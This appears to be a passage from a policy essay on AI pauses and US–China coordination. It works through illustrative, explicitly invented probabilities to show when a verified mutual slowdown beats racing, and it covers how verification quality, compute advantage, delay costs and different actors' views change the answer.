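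A short pause needs a purpose. Dean and Larsen think the year their compute cap would gain is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says it would be a blunder to pause fully and then restart in a worse position. He prefers adjusting the speed of AI development to what institutions can handle, but says nobody has settled what that would mean in practice. If companies and officials haven't worked it out before the next serious incident, he expects them to rush into a flawed version.

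### A rule for choosing

All the numbers in this part are invented. They show how the choice works and aren't estimates.

Suppose that racing without limits carries a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 10% chance of Chinese dominance. An agreement to slow down together would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6% but raise the chance of Chinese dominance to 15%, because China might cheat. The agreement would therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and increase the risk of Chinese dominance by 5. It is worth making if a catastrophe would be more than 1.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

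The general rule is to divide the amount that slowing down raises the chance of dominance by the amount it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Slowing down is the better choice if catastrophe is more than that many times as bad as dominance. The chance of catastrophe has to include disasters that Chinese AI might cause, since a careful American company can't prevent those by itself.

The quality of verification changes the answer most. The 6% and 15% could come from a deal that China has a 75% chance of keeping:

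- If China keeps the deal, the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the chance of dominance stays at 10%.
- If China cheats, they are 9% and 30%.

Better inspections would raise the chance that China complies:

| Chance that China complies | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of Chinese dominance | Catastrophe must be worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 75% | 6% | 15% | 1.25 |
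| 90% | 5.4% | 12% | 0.43 |

At 90%, the deal makes sense even for someone who considers Chinese dominance twice as bad as an AI catastrophe, but at 50% it makes sense only for someone who considers a catastrophe more than three times as bad as Chinese dominance.

A fair comparison must also include racing while sharing warnings and slowing alone. Suppose that sharing warnings cuts the chance of catastrophe to 9% and leaves the chance of dominance at 10%, while slowing alone gives 8% and 20%. Racing with warnings is then always better than racing without them. Compared with racing with warnings, slowing together lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 points and still raises the chance of dominance by 5, so it is the better choice only if catastrophe is more than about 1.7 times as bad as dominance, up from 1.25. Slowing alone carries more of both risks than slowing together, and makes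 sense only if no deal to slow together is available and catastrophe is more than ten times as bad as dominance.

Parrack's argument would change that last result. If the American advantage in compute means that slowing alone raises the chance of Chinese dominance only to 11%, then slowing alone becomes the best course for anyone who thinks catastrophe is between one and two times as bad as Chinese dominance. Slowing together is best for those who think catastrophe is more than twice as bad, and racing with warnings is best for those who think it is less bad. Whether Washington needs Beijing's agreement can therefore depend on how large and durable the compute advantage is.

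Delay also does harm, because it postpones the cures and wealth that AI may bring. If Chinese dominance counts as 100 units of harm and catastrophe as 150, the original deal prevents 6 units on average and adds 5, for a net gain of 1. If the delay itself does more than 1 unit of harm, the deal is no longer worth it. A small calculated advantage can't justify a long slowdown, whichever danger someone fears more.

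### Who would choose what

People who expect AI to stay under control will usually want to race. If racing carried a 1% chance of catastrophe and a deal cut it to 0.6%, catastrophe would have to be 12.5 times as bad as Chinese dominance to justify the same 5-point increase in the chance of that dominance. Jensen Huang puts the danger close to zero, so he would prefer racing at any plausible ratio. But someone who thinks 1% is realistic, and that the catastrophe could be human extinction, might still prefer the deal.

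People who fear permanent dictatorship may consider Chinese dominance nearly as bad as catastrophe. They would choose to race with warnings unless verification was good or the American advantage in compute was secure. Those who think Chinese dominance would be harsh but temporary, as Soviet control of Eastern Europe turned out to be, can accept more risk of it.

Beijing would make the same calculation, but with American dominance instead of Chinese dominance as the danger to weigh against catastrophe. Suppose the United States has a 40% chance of dominating China if both countries race, and a 30% chance if both slow down. Slowing down would then reduce both dangers, so China should agree to it however it weighs them. But if the deal kept China in second place and raised the chance of American dominance to 60%, China should agree only if catastrophe would be at least five times as bad as American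 dominance. A clause that protects the American lead can therefore make a deal acceptable to Washington but unacceptable to Beijing.

Many other countries would be exposed to an AI catastrophe whoever caused it, and they have less to gain than the United States from an American victory. Their governments have the most reason to want the two powers to slow down together, but little power to make that happen.
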